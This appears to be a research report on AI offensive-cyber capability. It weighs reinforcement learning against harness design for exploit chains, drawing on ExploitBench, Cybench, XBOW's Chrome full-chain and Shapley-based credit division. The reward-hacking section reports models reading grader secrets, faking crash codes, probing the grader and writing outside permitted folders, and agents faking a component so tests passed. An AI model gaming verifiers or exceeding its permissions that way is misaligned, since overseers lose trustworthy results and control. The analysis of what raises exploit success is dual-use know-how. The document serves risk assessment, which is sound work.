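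The tests may have missed some improvement, however. Wallace and colleagues calculated their margins of error for pass@12, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If training made the model reliable at puzzles it had solved one time in six, its single-attempt success rate on them could rise from 17 to nearly 100 per cent, while its pass@12 rate could rise only from 89 to nearly 100 per cent. Likewise, a score of zero on a range doesn't show whether the model got further before failing.

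### Whether training creates ability or makes it reliable

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test compares the trained model with its starting model over many attempts at each problem. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should do better on a single attempt (pass@1), but the starting model should catch up with more attempts. If training creates new ability, the trained model should stay ahead because the starting model will keep failing on some problems.

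Much of the evidence from mathematics and science suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) credits Yue and colleagues with showing in 2025 that starting models catch up with trained models when both get many attempts at each problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) adds that the starting models overtake the trained ones once the number of attempts reaches the hundreds, and that the trained models solve almost no problems that the starting models cannot. In its own tests, it counts a gain as new only if the starting model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. Few gains met that standard. Training mostly helped models finish within the length limit and answer more consistently.

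*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each, although its success rate on a single attempt was only 23.5 per cent.

Training may even reduce the range of problems a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.1 percentage points on pass@1, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The paper's explanation is that training concentrated the model on fewer approaches. The fall alone is weak evidence, because it could reflect a single problem, with the model solving 19 out of 30 instead of 20.

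The best evidence that training adds new abilities comes from longer tasks that use tools. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score from two attempts was higher than its starting model's best score from 16. *KARL* concludes that the training did more than make existing answers more likely. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training mainly improves reliability on problems the starting model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond that model's ability.

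A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so in principle it could produce almost any solution by luck. Whether a solution counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows. This matters especially for chains. If an attack has ten steps and the starting model completes each one half the time, it would finish about one attempt in 1,000 and have only a 6 per cent chance of finishing at least once in 64 attempts. If training raised its success rate to 90 per cent per step, it would finish 35 per cent of attempts. A pass@64 test of the whole attack would make the ability look new, even though the starting model could already do every step. *KARL*'s result may partly reflect the same effect, because searching also involves several dependent steps.

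For the same reason, training that only improves reliability could still be dangerous. It could turn a chain that almost never works into one that works a third of the time, but it wouldn't help if the chain included a step the model never completes. In ExploitBench, for example, most public models never escaped V8's sandbox, so making their earlier steps more reliable would not have produced a full exploit.

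If reinforcement learning does create ability, it could supply such a missing step, and testing the starting model would give less warning. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper whose title includes the claim that models learn new skills "by composing old ones". This claim is the most relevant to chains, because linking known primitives in an unfamiliar order would be such a skill, but it needs testing on real exploits.

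In security, the results from Du and colleagues come closest to a pass@k comparison. The trained planner raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on the first attempt from 22 to 35 per cent. Over repeated attempts with no memory of earlier failures, it raised the share of tasks solved only from 42.5 to 45.5 per cent, a gain of six tasks out of 200. The gain shrank as the number of attempts grew, as it would if training had mainly improved reliability. The planner helped much more when it could use feedback from earlier attempts, so the lack of feedback may partly explain why it added so few new solutions.

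Du and colleagues also found that attempts without memory often repeat one another. On one flaw, all eight attempts were slight variations of the same idea. If reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of approaches further, chains with one unusual step could become harder to complete, even as ordinary chains become easier.

### Reward hacking in exploit tasks

Reinforcement learning makes any behavior that earns a reward more likely, even if the researchers didn't want it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and finds that the one trained by reinforcement learning took illegitimate shortcuts much more often. Security tasks add to the risk because the skills that help a model attack the target can also help it attack the verifier.

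Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *PoC-Gym* that researchers often treat a printed message or a new file as a sign that an exploit worked, although a program can produce either without triggering the vulnerability. A model trained on such a check could learn to print the message without writing a working exploit.

Lee and Brumley closed two loopholes in early versions of ExploitBench. One let a model read the grader's secret values from the disk, and the other let it end the program with a code that looked like a crash. They then audited 615 runs of the finished test, fewer than the 1,107 that nine models with three runs on each of 41 flaws would produce. The largest group of findings was 429 submissions with hardcoded addresses. These earned no credit because the addresses stopped working when the grader rearranged memory.

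Not all of the 429 were attempts to cheat. Lee and Brumley's main example is an obvious placeholder number, which a model might have used in an unfinished exploit. The audit also found 19 cases in which models tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and two in which they tried to write files outside the permitted folder. The system blocked all of them.

A weak check would matter more in training than in these tests. Giving credit for a copied address would inflate one score in a test, but in training it would make the model more likely to copy addresses in future attempts, and it might not learn to find them. Lee and Brumley similarly argue against using a language model as the judge, because inconsistent verdicts on the same exploit would add random errors to the reward and make it harder for the model to learn what worked.

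Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Du and colleagues found three tasks in their test where CyberGym's own solution failed the check. If a training set contained many such tasks, the model would learn nothing from them or learn to avoid the right approach.

Someone training a model for real attacks would care about only some of these problems. They would reward a model for succeeding through an unintended flaw, as Mythos Preview did in ExploitGym, because the exploit still runs unauthorised code on the target. A copied address or a faked crash would be useless to them.

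### From gpt-oss to current models

Models have improved since OpenAI's 2025 result. Both gpt-oss and o3 scored zero even on easy ranges, but by 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far through AISI's 32-step attack as Claude Opus 4.5 had. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and a better starting model occasionally succeeds at harder tasks. Newer models are probably also less limited by the poor time management and clumsy tool use that hurt gpt-oss's performance.

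Better training tasks may matter too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no zero-days from real software. Supervised fine-tuning did not improve gpt-oss, but Yang and colleagues later used the same method, with tasks built from real flaws, to nearly double Qwen 3.5's CyberGym score. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because CyberGym tests only how well a model triggers known flaws.

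Better general training could also leave less for security training to add. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss gained little partly because it had already had so much reinforcement learning, and developers may have trained newer open-weight models even more thoroughly. Finding out which effect is larger would require repeating the study on a current open-weight model with a similar budget, and measuring single attempts and partial progress through a range as well as complete successes.

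The study is therefore good evidence about gpt-oss with a few hundred puzzles and basic tools, but a poor guide to the most an attacker could get from a 2026 model. Its finding on harnesses is even narrower because Wallace and colleagues did not test software that tracks progress and delegates parts of a task to other agents, although they note that such software had improved results in earlier studies.

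## What an expert-built harness adds

The gpt-oss study used only basic tools. More recent studies have run the same model in several harnesses, which shows what the harness adds. In security tests, a better harness helped models with the middle stages of an attack and sometimes made them much cheaper to run, but it rarely got them through the hardest stage. However, these studies mostly used general-purpose harnesses. The best public example of experts directing a model against a difficult target is the security company XBOW's attack on Chrome, but nobody has measured how the model would have done without the experts.

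### What the parts of a harness do

Without tools, a model can only predict what a program will do, and over hundreds of steps some predictions will be wrong. Tools let the model check its predictions. In ExploitBench, the model can run commands, read and write files, rebuild V8 with its own debugging code and stop the program midway to inspect its memory. A few general tools may be enough. Dan, Da and colleagues tested three harnesses on software repairs in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). One offered only a command line, while the other two added separate tools for reading, searching and editing. The choice of harness made almost no difference to the number of repairs for two of the three models tested.

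Memory matters because a model keeps nothing between steps except the record that the harness gives back to it. If each step adds t tokens and the harness returns the whole record every time, the model reads a total of

t × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens over n steps. A run that is twice as long therefore requires about four times as much reading. Providers charge less for text that a model has just read, but long runs are still expensive, and eventually the record exceeds what the model can read at once. Many harnesses therefore replace older parts with a summary, which may leave out a memory address or the reason the model rejected an idea.

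Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, compared one model's token use in five harnesses on a puzzle that none of them solved. In OpenAI's Codex, the record of the session grew to 81,000 tokens over 144 steps, and the model read 5.3 million tokens in total. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read 18.2 million tokens over 219 steps, although the harness shortened the record three times. The model wrote much longer responses in Claude Code, and each response was added to the record it read at the next step.

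A harness can also divide the work. A model that plans and acts in one long exchange may focus on a detail and neglect the goal. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), one harness has the model write a plan, then begin a new exchange with only the task and the plan. Another has the same model plan, act and review in separate roles. On harder questions, these harnesses made fewer tool calls than a simple loop and recovered from mistakes more often.

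Several agents can work in parallel, which saves time and reduces the risk of spending the whole budget on one bad approach. But Du and colleagues found that identical agents often try the same approach. Agents try a wider range of approaches if the harness gives each one a different part of the code, different instructions or a record of what the others have tried.

Independent checking stops an agent from building the next stage of a chain on a result it hasn't achieved. Dan and colleagues found that some agents made a fake software component when they couldn't download the real one. Their repairs passed the tests in the agents' working environment but failed in a clean copy. A harness for exploit development can likewise run each exploit against a fresh copy of the target.

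Finally, a harness controls the budget. Some models stop too early, as Opus 4.7 often did in ExploitGym, while others continue long after they stop making progress. In the repair study, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran four harnesses in parallel, solved puzzles took 5.7 minutes on average and unsolved ones took 83.8. A strict time limit would have saved most of the money spent on the unsolved puzzles, but it would also have prevented some successes, because two puzzles in a later experiment took more than 40 minutes to solve.

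### ExploitBench with three harnesses

Lee and Brumley ran all nine models in ExploitBench twice, once in a simple harness and once with coaching, which consisted of three automatic messages. One told a model to test what it had if it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything. Another, sent after three-quarters of the turns, told it to focus on the best result it could still reach. The last asked a model that stopped early to continue. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, a general programming tool with its own prompts and memory management.

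The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model exploited to a given stage in at least one of three runs.

| Model and harness | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, simple | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
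| Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Kimi K2.6, simple | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| Kimi K2.6, coached | 21 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $7 |
| Mythos Preview, simple | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

GPT-5.5 built primitives inside V8's sandbox for many more flaws with either coaching or Codex than with neither. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model's results in the simple harness were fairly consistent from run to run. On the 13 flaws where it reached this stage at least once, it did so in 31 of 39 runs. It evidently had the skill to get further on some of the other flaws but didn't use it without help.

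Neither harness helped GPT-5.5 get out of the sandbox more often. Codex only helped it complete the last step on a flaw that it had almost fully exploited in the simple harness. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw in all three of its runs in the simple harness. The better of the two harnesses closed about 40 per cent of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in building primitives inside the sandbox, but only about 6 per cent of the gap in complete exploits.

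The saving from Codex could matter more to an attacker than the single extra exploit. At these prices, five Codex runs cost about as much as one run with the simple harness. If each run independently has a one-in-three chance of success, five runs give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Lee and Brumley attribute the saving partly to GPT-5.5 stopping earlier in Codex and partly to Codex's memory management, which the simple harness lacks.

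Gemini 3.1 Pro's decline is harder to interpret. With coaching, it built primitives for half as many flaws, but it also reached the relevant code for only 29 flaws, down from 40. Reaching that code mostly requires reading the patch, which coaching shouldn't make harder. Lee and Brumley report that failed connections to the model roughly tripled and ended runs early, which probably explains part of the decline. They still conclude that a harness tuned for one model may not suit another. The Claude results are clearer evidence for this, because coaching changed most of those models' scores very little and raised the cost.

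Even the simple harness included a verifier, which the model could call any number of times to check which of the 16 capabilities it had demonstrated. Attackers working on other software would have to build such a check themselves, and ExploitBench does not measure how much worse the models would do without it.

### Why Anthropic's totals are higher

Cheng and colleagues count 21 complete exploits for Mythos Preview by combining the simple and coached runs, which Lee and Brumley count separately. If both sources used the same runs, Mythos Preview exploited 13 flaws in both conditions, five only without coaching and three only with it. Its successes varied from run to run, so differences this small could easily be chance. The combined total is best understood as the result of six attempts per flaw, while each of Lee and Brumley's figures comes from three.

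Cheng and colleagues also credit one other model, using a proprietary harness, with two complete exploits, while Lee and Brumley's paper reports only one, by GPT-5.5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* gives the same totals of 21 and two, from a conference presentation. The second exploit may come from runs added after the paper, but neither source explains it. The magazine describes the coaching as occasional human hints, but Lee and Brumley say the harness sent the messages automatically. A person who understood the flaw could have given much more useful advice than a reminder to submit something.

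### One model in five harnesses

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared harnesses more directly by running one mid-range model, alias2-mini, in five of them. Each harness got one attempt at each of 33 Cybench puzzles. Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe are general programming tools. CAI was built for security work and has a small set of tools, a limit of 100 turns and a spending limit of $10 per puzzle. GCAI is a short program that a language model developed by repeatedly rewriting the code and keeping the changes that scored better on Cybench puzzles.

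The researchers then ran four of the harnesses together, leaving out Mistral Vibe. In one experiment, the four worked on each puzzle at the same time, without communicating, until one found the correct answer. In the other, they did the same but could share findings in a common file.

| Harness | Puzzles solved, out of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
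| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Any of the four, run separately | 17 | $8,841 |
| The four in a race | 17 | $7,322 |
| The four sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 |

The harness clearly affected the result, since the same model solved between 7 and 15 puzzles depending on which one it used. But the specialised harnesses did no better than the general ones, even though one specialised harness had been tuned on puzzles from the same collection. CAI's low score may reflect its spending limit as well as its design. Codex matched Claude Code's score at a third of the cost.

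Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best harness is a combination of different ones. Their evidence is weak because they never tested whether repeated attempts with a single harness would do as well. Four different harnesses with one attempt each together solved 17 puzzles. In the closest comparison, a separate test with different time and spending limits, the same model solved 16 with three attempts at each puzzle. The fair test would be four attempts with Codex, which would also have cost less.

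The evidence that cooperation helped is weaker still. The researchers list five puzzles that the harnesses solved when sharing findings but not in the race. CAI solved three of them without reading the shared file or writing to it. It had failed all three when run separately, so chance or some other difference in conditions must explain its later successes. Information from another agent could therefore have helped solve at most two of the five. The totals are also inconsistent. The harnesses solved 17 puzzles in the race, so gaining five and losing only one, as the researchers report, would give 21 with sharing, not 19.

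Other results in the paper conflict too. In the main results, the four harnesses together solved 17 puzzles, but an appendix puts the total at 29. The discussion calls GCAI indispensable to the best combination of three, although in the main results it solved no puzzle that the others missed. Some of these passages may describe runs from before the researchers blocked ways of finding a flag without solving the puzzle, but the paper does not say so.

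Seven of the eight authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini, CAI and GCAI, so the company has an interest in showing that buyers need a system that combines harnesses. This doesn't make the individual scores unreliable, and the company's own two harnesses did worse than its competitors' best tools. But the conclusion that suits its business depends on the weakest part of the data, a difference of two to four puzzles in single runs.

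### Coding and general tasks

Tests outside security are larger and show how much the effect of a harness can vary. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on 642 software repair tasks. Starace gave five models three attempts at each question from GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as a web browser. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness. The GAIA figures are for the harder of the two levels Starace tested.

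| Test | Model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GLM-5.3 | 0.9 |
| Software repair | Kimi K3 | 1.7 |
| Software repair | Inkling | 7.5 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
| GAIA | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 |
| GAIA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 |

In the repair study, the choice of model accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variation in success, and the choice of harness for 0.3 per cent. Both shares are small partly because most of the variation came from the tasks and from chance. The models also solved between 84 and 98 per cent of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to help. Token use varied more than success did. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in the command-line harness as in the most efficient one.

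Starace's best-known figure, a difference of 28 points for Opus 4.7, excludes the many attempts that a software fault interrupted. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. Restricting the analysis to questions that every combination of model and harness completed at least once also gives a result close to 14. The simple loop had different tools from the other two harnesses, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so some of Opus 4.7's improvement may have come from better tools and not from dividing up the work.

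Stronger models didn't generally depend less on the harness, although Starace had expected them to. With interrupted attempts excluded, Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured harnesses on the harder questions than the weaker Sonnet 4.6 did. GPT-5.5's performance changed little at either difficulty level. All five models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and a model that plans at length before acting might need less planning from the harness.

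Starace cites an older coding result with an even larger gain. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 per cent of a set of repair tasks in one study and 62.2 per cent after researchers put more effort into getting the best from it. Together with the 2026 results, this suggests that a harness helps most when a model can do the individual steps but often fails to combine them. It adds little if the model already solves nearly everything, and a general harness won't help if the model can't do a necessary step, as with most public models and V8's sandbox.

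### XBOW's Chrome chain

XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to build an attack on Chrome in August 2026, nearly three months before Anthropic published its own. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes a chain of three zero-days that only required the victim to load a web page. The first gave the attacker control of memory inside V8's sandbox. The second, in the code that reads animated images, let the attacker make a single precise change to memory outside that sandbox. The third, in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the browser's outer sandbox, turned that change into the ability to run code on a Windows computer.

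Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome exploit. The payment is stronger outside evidence than exists for Anthropic's chain, because Google paid for the complete attack rather than only crediting the separate flaws.

XBOW says it built the winning chain in six days, from 2 to 7 August, and spent about $40,000 on AI use. One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, directed the agents. He estimates that such a chain would previously have taken a team of four between six and nine months.

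The result also depended on work done before the six days. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete Chrome chain took two months. By August the team had experience with the target and a method that worked. It had also built the exploit from interchangeable parts and prepared backups, which it needed when it learned that Google already knew about one of the flaws. The $40,000 covers only AI use during the six days, not salaries or the earlier months.

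Backups help a chain in the same way retries do. Suppose each of three parts has a 30 per cent chance of becoming unusable before the chain is finished. All three remain usable 34 per cent of the time without backups, and one independent backup for each part raises the chance of a complete chain to 75 per cent. A team can have backups ready only if it finds more flaws than it needs and understands which ones can replace each other.

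According to XBOW, the agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, and wrote proofs of concept and first drafts of the exploit. The researchers chose the targets, supplied background knowledge, challenged the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine into a chain. Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* reports Dolan-Gavitt's point that the work took considerable human expertise and judgement.

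XBOW's account doesn't show how much the specialist and the model each contributed. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the work with a less experienced person using the same model and budget, and again with the specialist using a weaker model. The time saved since the first chain doesn't measure either contribution, because the team had also gained experience and reusable parts.

### Whether the model or the system matters more

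Lee and Brumley found that switching models changed the number of complete exploits far more than switching harnesses did. This is good evidence that ordinary harnesses can't make up for a weaker model at the hardest stage. But neither the three coaching messages nor Codex contained any expert knowledge of V8, so a harness with specialised tools and advice for escaping V8's sandbox might do better.

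XBOW's complete attack on Chrome combined a strong model with expert direction, so its success can't be credited to the direction alone. The use of a public model, while Anthropic was still keeping its strongest models from the public, appears to favour the harness as the explanation. But that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also much better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5, and its ExploitBench score was above Mythos Preview's early score. The experts clearly added the choice of flaws, which ExploitBench does not test.

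The same distinction applies to the argument that even a small, cheap model is good enough if a harness gives it the right code. This is most plausible for finding flaws, because recognising an error in a short piece of code is far easier than searching millions of lines for it. A harness could divide a program into pieces for a small model to examine one at a time. But a test that gives the model only faulty code would exaggerate its ability, because someone has already done the searching. A useful test would include many harmless pieces and count the false alarms, which people or other programs would have to check.

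For exploitation, ExploitBench comes close to testing the argument, since it gives every model the patch, which shows which lines are faulty. Even with that information, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7, the two cheapest models, seldom triggered a flaw and never built a primitive. Coaching changed the number of flaws each model triggered by only one.

However, cheap models can make many more attempts for the same money. A run with Haiku 4.5 cost 81 cents on average, so about 250 of them would cost as much as one simple run with Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley made only three attempts per flaw. More attempts would probably trigger more flaws, but would produce complete exploits only if the model occasionally succeeded at every later stage, and none of Haiku 4.5's runs got that far.

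A larger budget also helps strong models more than weak ones, as the longer runs in ExploitGym showed. A harness that only keeps an agent running is therefore most useful with a model that can still make progress.

A harness may help more with attacks on networks than with attacks on browsers. Anthropic's 2025 toolkit, for example, worked on networks when models could barely write exploits. Many steps in a network intrusion are routine, and software can perform them reliably once the model has chosen what to do. Escaping a browser's sandbox requires new reasoning about a particular flaw, which is much harder to build into a tool in advance.

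## How the ingredients combine

The model's and the harness's contributions to an attack often can't be separated, because the value of one ingredient depends on which others are present. For example, a harness that tests every exploit may greatly help a model that doesn't check its own work, but add almost nothing once the model has been trained to run its own tests.

### Complements and substitutes

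Two ingredients have additive effects if each raises the score by the same amount with or without the other. They are complements if they add more together than the sum of what each adds alone, and substitutes if they add less. The interaction term measures the difference. For security training and an expert-built harness, it is

I = S(both) − S(training only) − S(harness only) + S(neither)

where S is the score on some test. The term is zero for additive effects, positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

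The numbers in this table are invented. They give the share of attempts in which a model completes an exploit chain. A minimal harness stands in for "no harness", because a model can't act without one.

| | Bare-bones harness | Expert-built harness |
|---|---|---|
| Without security training | 5% | 10% |
| With security training | 15% | 40% |

The model scores 5 per cent with neither ingredient, 15 per cent with training alone and 10 per cent with the expert-built harness alone. If the effects were additive, it would score 20 per cent with both. It scores 40 per cent, so the interaction term is 40 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 20 points, and the two ingredients are complements.

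The sign of the interaction term can depend on what the test counts. Suppose the chance of completing a single step is 50 per cent with neither training nor the harness, 60 per cent with either one and 70 per cent with both. Their effects on one step are additive. Over a chain of four such steps, the success rates become 6, 13 and 24 per cent, and the interaction term is about +4 points, so long chains make the ingredients look more like complements. Repeated attempts have the opposite effect and make them look more like substitutes. If the success rates for one attempt at a task are 10 per cent with neither, 20 per cent with either one and 30 per cent with both, ten independent attempts raise them to 65, 89 and 97 per cent, and the term is about −16 points.

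*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents on simulated office work, measures the interaction between two additions to a harness. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one addition raised the success rate by 47 points and the other by 54, but the interaction was −51, so both together added only about 50, roughly what each added alone. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gains were 22 and 26 points, and the interaction of −9 could easily have been chance. The same two additions can therefore be close substitutes for one model and roughly additive for another.

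### Dividing the credit

When ingredients interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which developers add them. In the invented example, two teams both go from 5 per cent to 40. The team that trains the model first gains 10 points from training and then 25 from the harness. The team that builds the harness first gains 5 points from the harness and then 30 from training. Both teams report their measurements correctly, but they disagree about which ingredient mattered more.

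The Shapley value, a method from game theory, settles the matter by averaging over all possible orders. Training gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the harness gets (25 + 5)/2 = 15, which together make up the whole gain of 35. With two ingredients, this amounts to giving each one its effect alone plus half the interaction. For n ingredients, the share of ingredient i is

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [S(P and i) − S(P)]

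where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of ingredients that come before i in each order. Calculating it exactly requires a score for every combination, which means 4 scores for two ingredients and 32 for five.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five harness components: tools, memory, planning instructions, structured reasoning and a prompt to review each step. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered questions that require combining several facts and received scores from 0 to 1. Tools had a Shapley value (average contribution to the score across combinations) of 0.177. The values for the other four components ranged from −0.029 for planning to 0.028 for structured reasoning.

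When Liu added the reviewing prompt to a model that had only tools, the average score over ten repetitions fell from 0.233 to 0.193. The prompt's Shapley value of 0.004 suggested that it was harmless because the value averaged combinations in which the prompt helped with others in which it hurt. In a single run with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the same change raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. *Who's the MVP?* (2025), which applied Shapley values to agent components earlier, reports that components with high values give predictable gains in combination, but Liu's results are a reason to test the particular combination anyway.

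A fair division of credit is also a poor measure of risk. In the invented example, the harness's share is an average of 15 points, but the effect of publishing it depends on which model attackers already have. If they have the trained model, the harness raises their success rate from 15 to 40 per cent, a gain of 25 points. If they have only the untrained model, the harness adds 5 points now, but a later release of the trained model would then add 30 points instead of 10.

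### What eight GPU-hours can add

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no help from other people or stronger models. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, in an existing harness for capture-the-flag puzzles. They tested it on 36 high-school puzzles from InterCode CTF and kept another 54 for developing improvements. The unimproved agent solved, on average, 58 per cent of the test puzzles in one attempt.

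They then tried five ways of improving it:

- repeating the whole attempt;
- allowing more rounds of action within an attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the harness's workflow.

The researchers had a budget of eight hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip, costing less than $36. They raised the success rate from 58 per cent to at least 81 per cent, a relative increase of more than 40 per cent, or about eight more puzzles out of 36.

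The size of the gain depended on whether the attacker could reset the target. For targets the attacker couldn't reset, such as a live login page, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt. The table shows what the budget allowed in each case.

| Improvement | Resettable target | Target that does not reset |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attempt | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds | Impossible |
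| More rounds per attempt | 5 attempts of 50 rounds | Helped up to 40 rounds, then stopped helping |
| Rewriting the instructions | Up to 15 attempts, with the largest gain | Impossible |
| Fine-tuning on successes | At most 3 attempts afterwards | Used 7.1 of the 8 hours |
| Redesigning the workflow | At most 3 attempts afterwards | About 2 hours per redesign |

Rewriting the instructions worked better than simply retrying, even though it allowed fewer than half as many attempts. Rewriting needs both a verifier to detect failure and a reset so the model can start again. Without a reset, the attacker has to make the improvements beforehand, which used most of the budget.

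Ingredients also compete for a fixed budget. An attacker who spends most of it on fine-tuning has little left for repeated attempts, so the two may look like substitutes with eight hours but turn out to be complements with eighty. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model on only 33 successful attempts improved its results on new puzzles, however many attempts it had. When they trained it for longer, its solutions became more alike, and it gained less from additional attempts.

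The model dates from 2024, so the 40 per cent figure is limited evidence about current systems. A model that solves 58 per cent of puzzles can improve by at most 72 per cent in relative terms. The best fine-tuned model that Zhuo and colleagues tested in 2025 already solved 83.5 per cent of InterCode CTF, though in a different harness, so it could not improve by 40 per cent. The puzzles are also far easier than chaining flaws in real software. The contrast between the two kinds of target probably does carry over, because it follows from the number of attempts each one permits.

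### How one ingredient becomes another

The Princeton study fine-tuned a model on its own successful runs inside a harness, so the harness indirectly helped shape the model's weights. CTF-Dojo worked the same way. When its runs used human write-ups as hints, training on the successful ones passed human expertise into another model's weights.

Skill can also pass from a model into a harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model builds a harness for a weaker one. The strong model sees only 5 per cent of a test's examples and has to write software that helps the weaker model with the rest. The weaker model can then benefit from the strong model's general training through ordinary code, without any change to its own weights.

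These conversions make simple comparisons misleading. Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model credit the whole gain to training, although an expert-built harness may have produced the training examples. Running the final test without the harness would not remove its contribution.

### What a model can absorb from its harness

Gai, Block and Risteski tested whether training can transfer everything a harness does into a model's weights. If it could, the harness would only be a temporary aid. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), they recorded a model working inside a harness on non-security tasks, trained a copy of it to reproduce the records in one pass, and tested the copy without the harness.

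In the most realistic experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered questions from mathematics competitions. The harness sampled many independent solutions from the model and then had it combine them in stages, calling it up to 85 times per question. The model solved about 31 per cent of the problems alone and 43.6 per cent in the harness. The trained copies levelled off near 36 per cent, so they kept roughly 40 per cent of the harness's gain. As the harness grew, its results kept improving, but the copies stopped improving and eventually got much worse.

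Gai and colleagues looked for the cause in smaller experiments with nested brackets and a box-pushing puzzle. Using more examples, longer training or different record formats did not close the gap. A simpler harness was easier to learn, and a large enough copy could match or beat the original model in its harness. In a separate 20-step arithmetic task, a model without the harness caught up only after learning to write out at least 19 of the steps.

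In the mathematics experiment, replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter copy with a 4-billion-parameter model also closed the gap. This is weaker evidence that the larger model absorbed more of the harness, because it was probably better at mathematics to begin with.

Gai and colleagues also prove that some harnesses are too powerful for a model to absorb fully. In their example, the task is to decide whether a route leads from one point to another on a map of N points joined by one-way links. A harness can solve this by asking the model only whether a link joins two particular points, and keeping a list of the points it has already reached. This takes at most N² trivial questions. A model that has to answer from the whole map at once, with a fixed number of layers and only a short stretch of reasoning, can't solve the task for every map. The proof assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which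 is widely believed but unproven. Roughly, this means that some search problems can't be solved in any fixed number of parallel steps.

An intruder exploring a network faces a similar problem, since each stolen password may open a link to another machine. But the proof covers only short reasoning, so it does not rule out a model doing the search itself by reasoning at length. The arithmetic experiment suggests that longer reasoning helps.

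A harness provides some information that training cannot. A model can learn in training how to defeat ASLR, for example, but it still needs a tool that reads the running program to find out which addresses are in use.

### Does a harness help only models that are nearly there?

One hypothesis is that a harness lets a model complete an exploit chain only if the model could almost do so alone. Below some threshold of ability, even a very good harness would not help. If this is right, publishing a harness adds little risk until models reach the threshold, and then adds a lot at once.

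ExploitBench fits the hypothesis, because Codex enabled GPT-5.5 to complete an exploit only for a flaw that the model had almost fully exploited in the simple harness. But this is a single case, and none of the harnesses in that test contained expert knowledge of the target.

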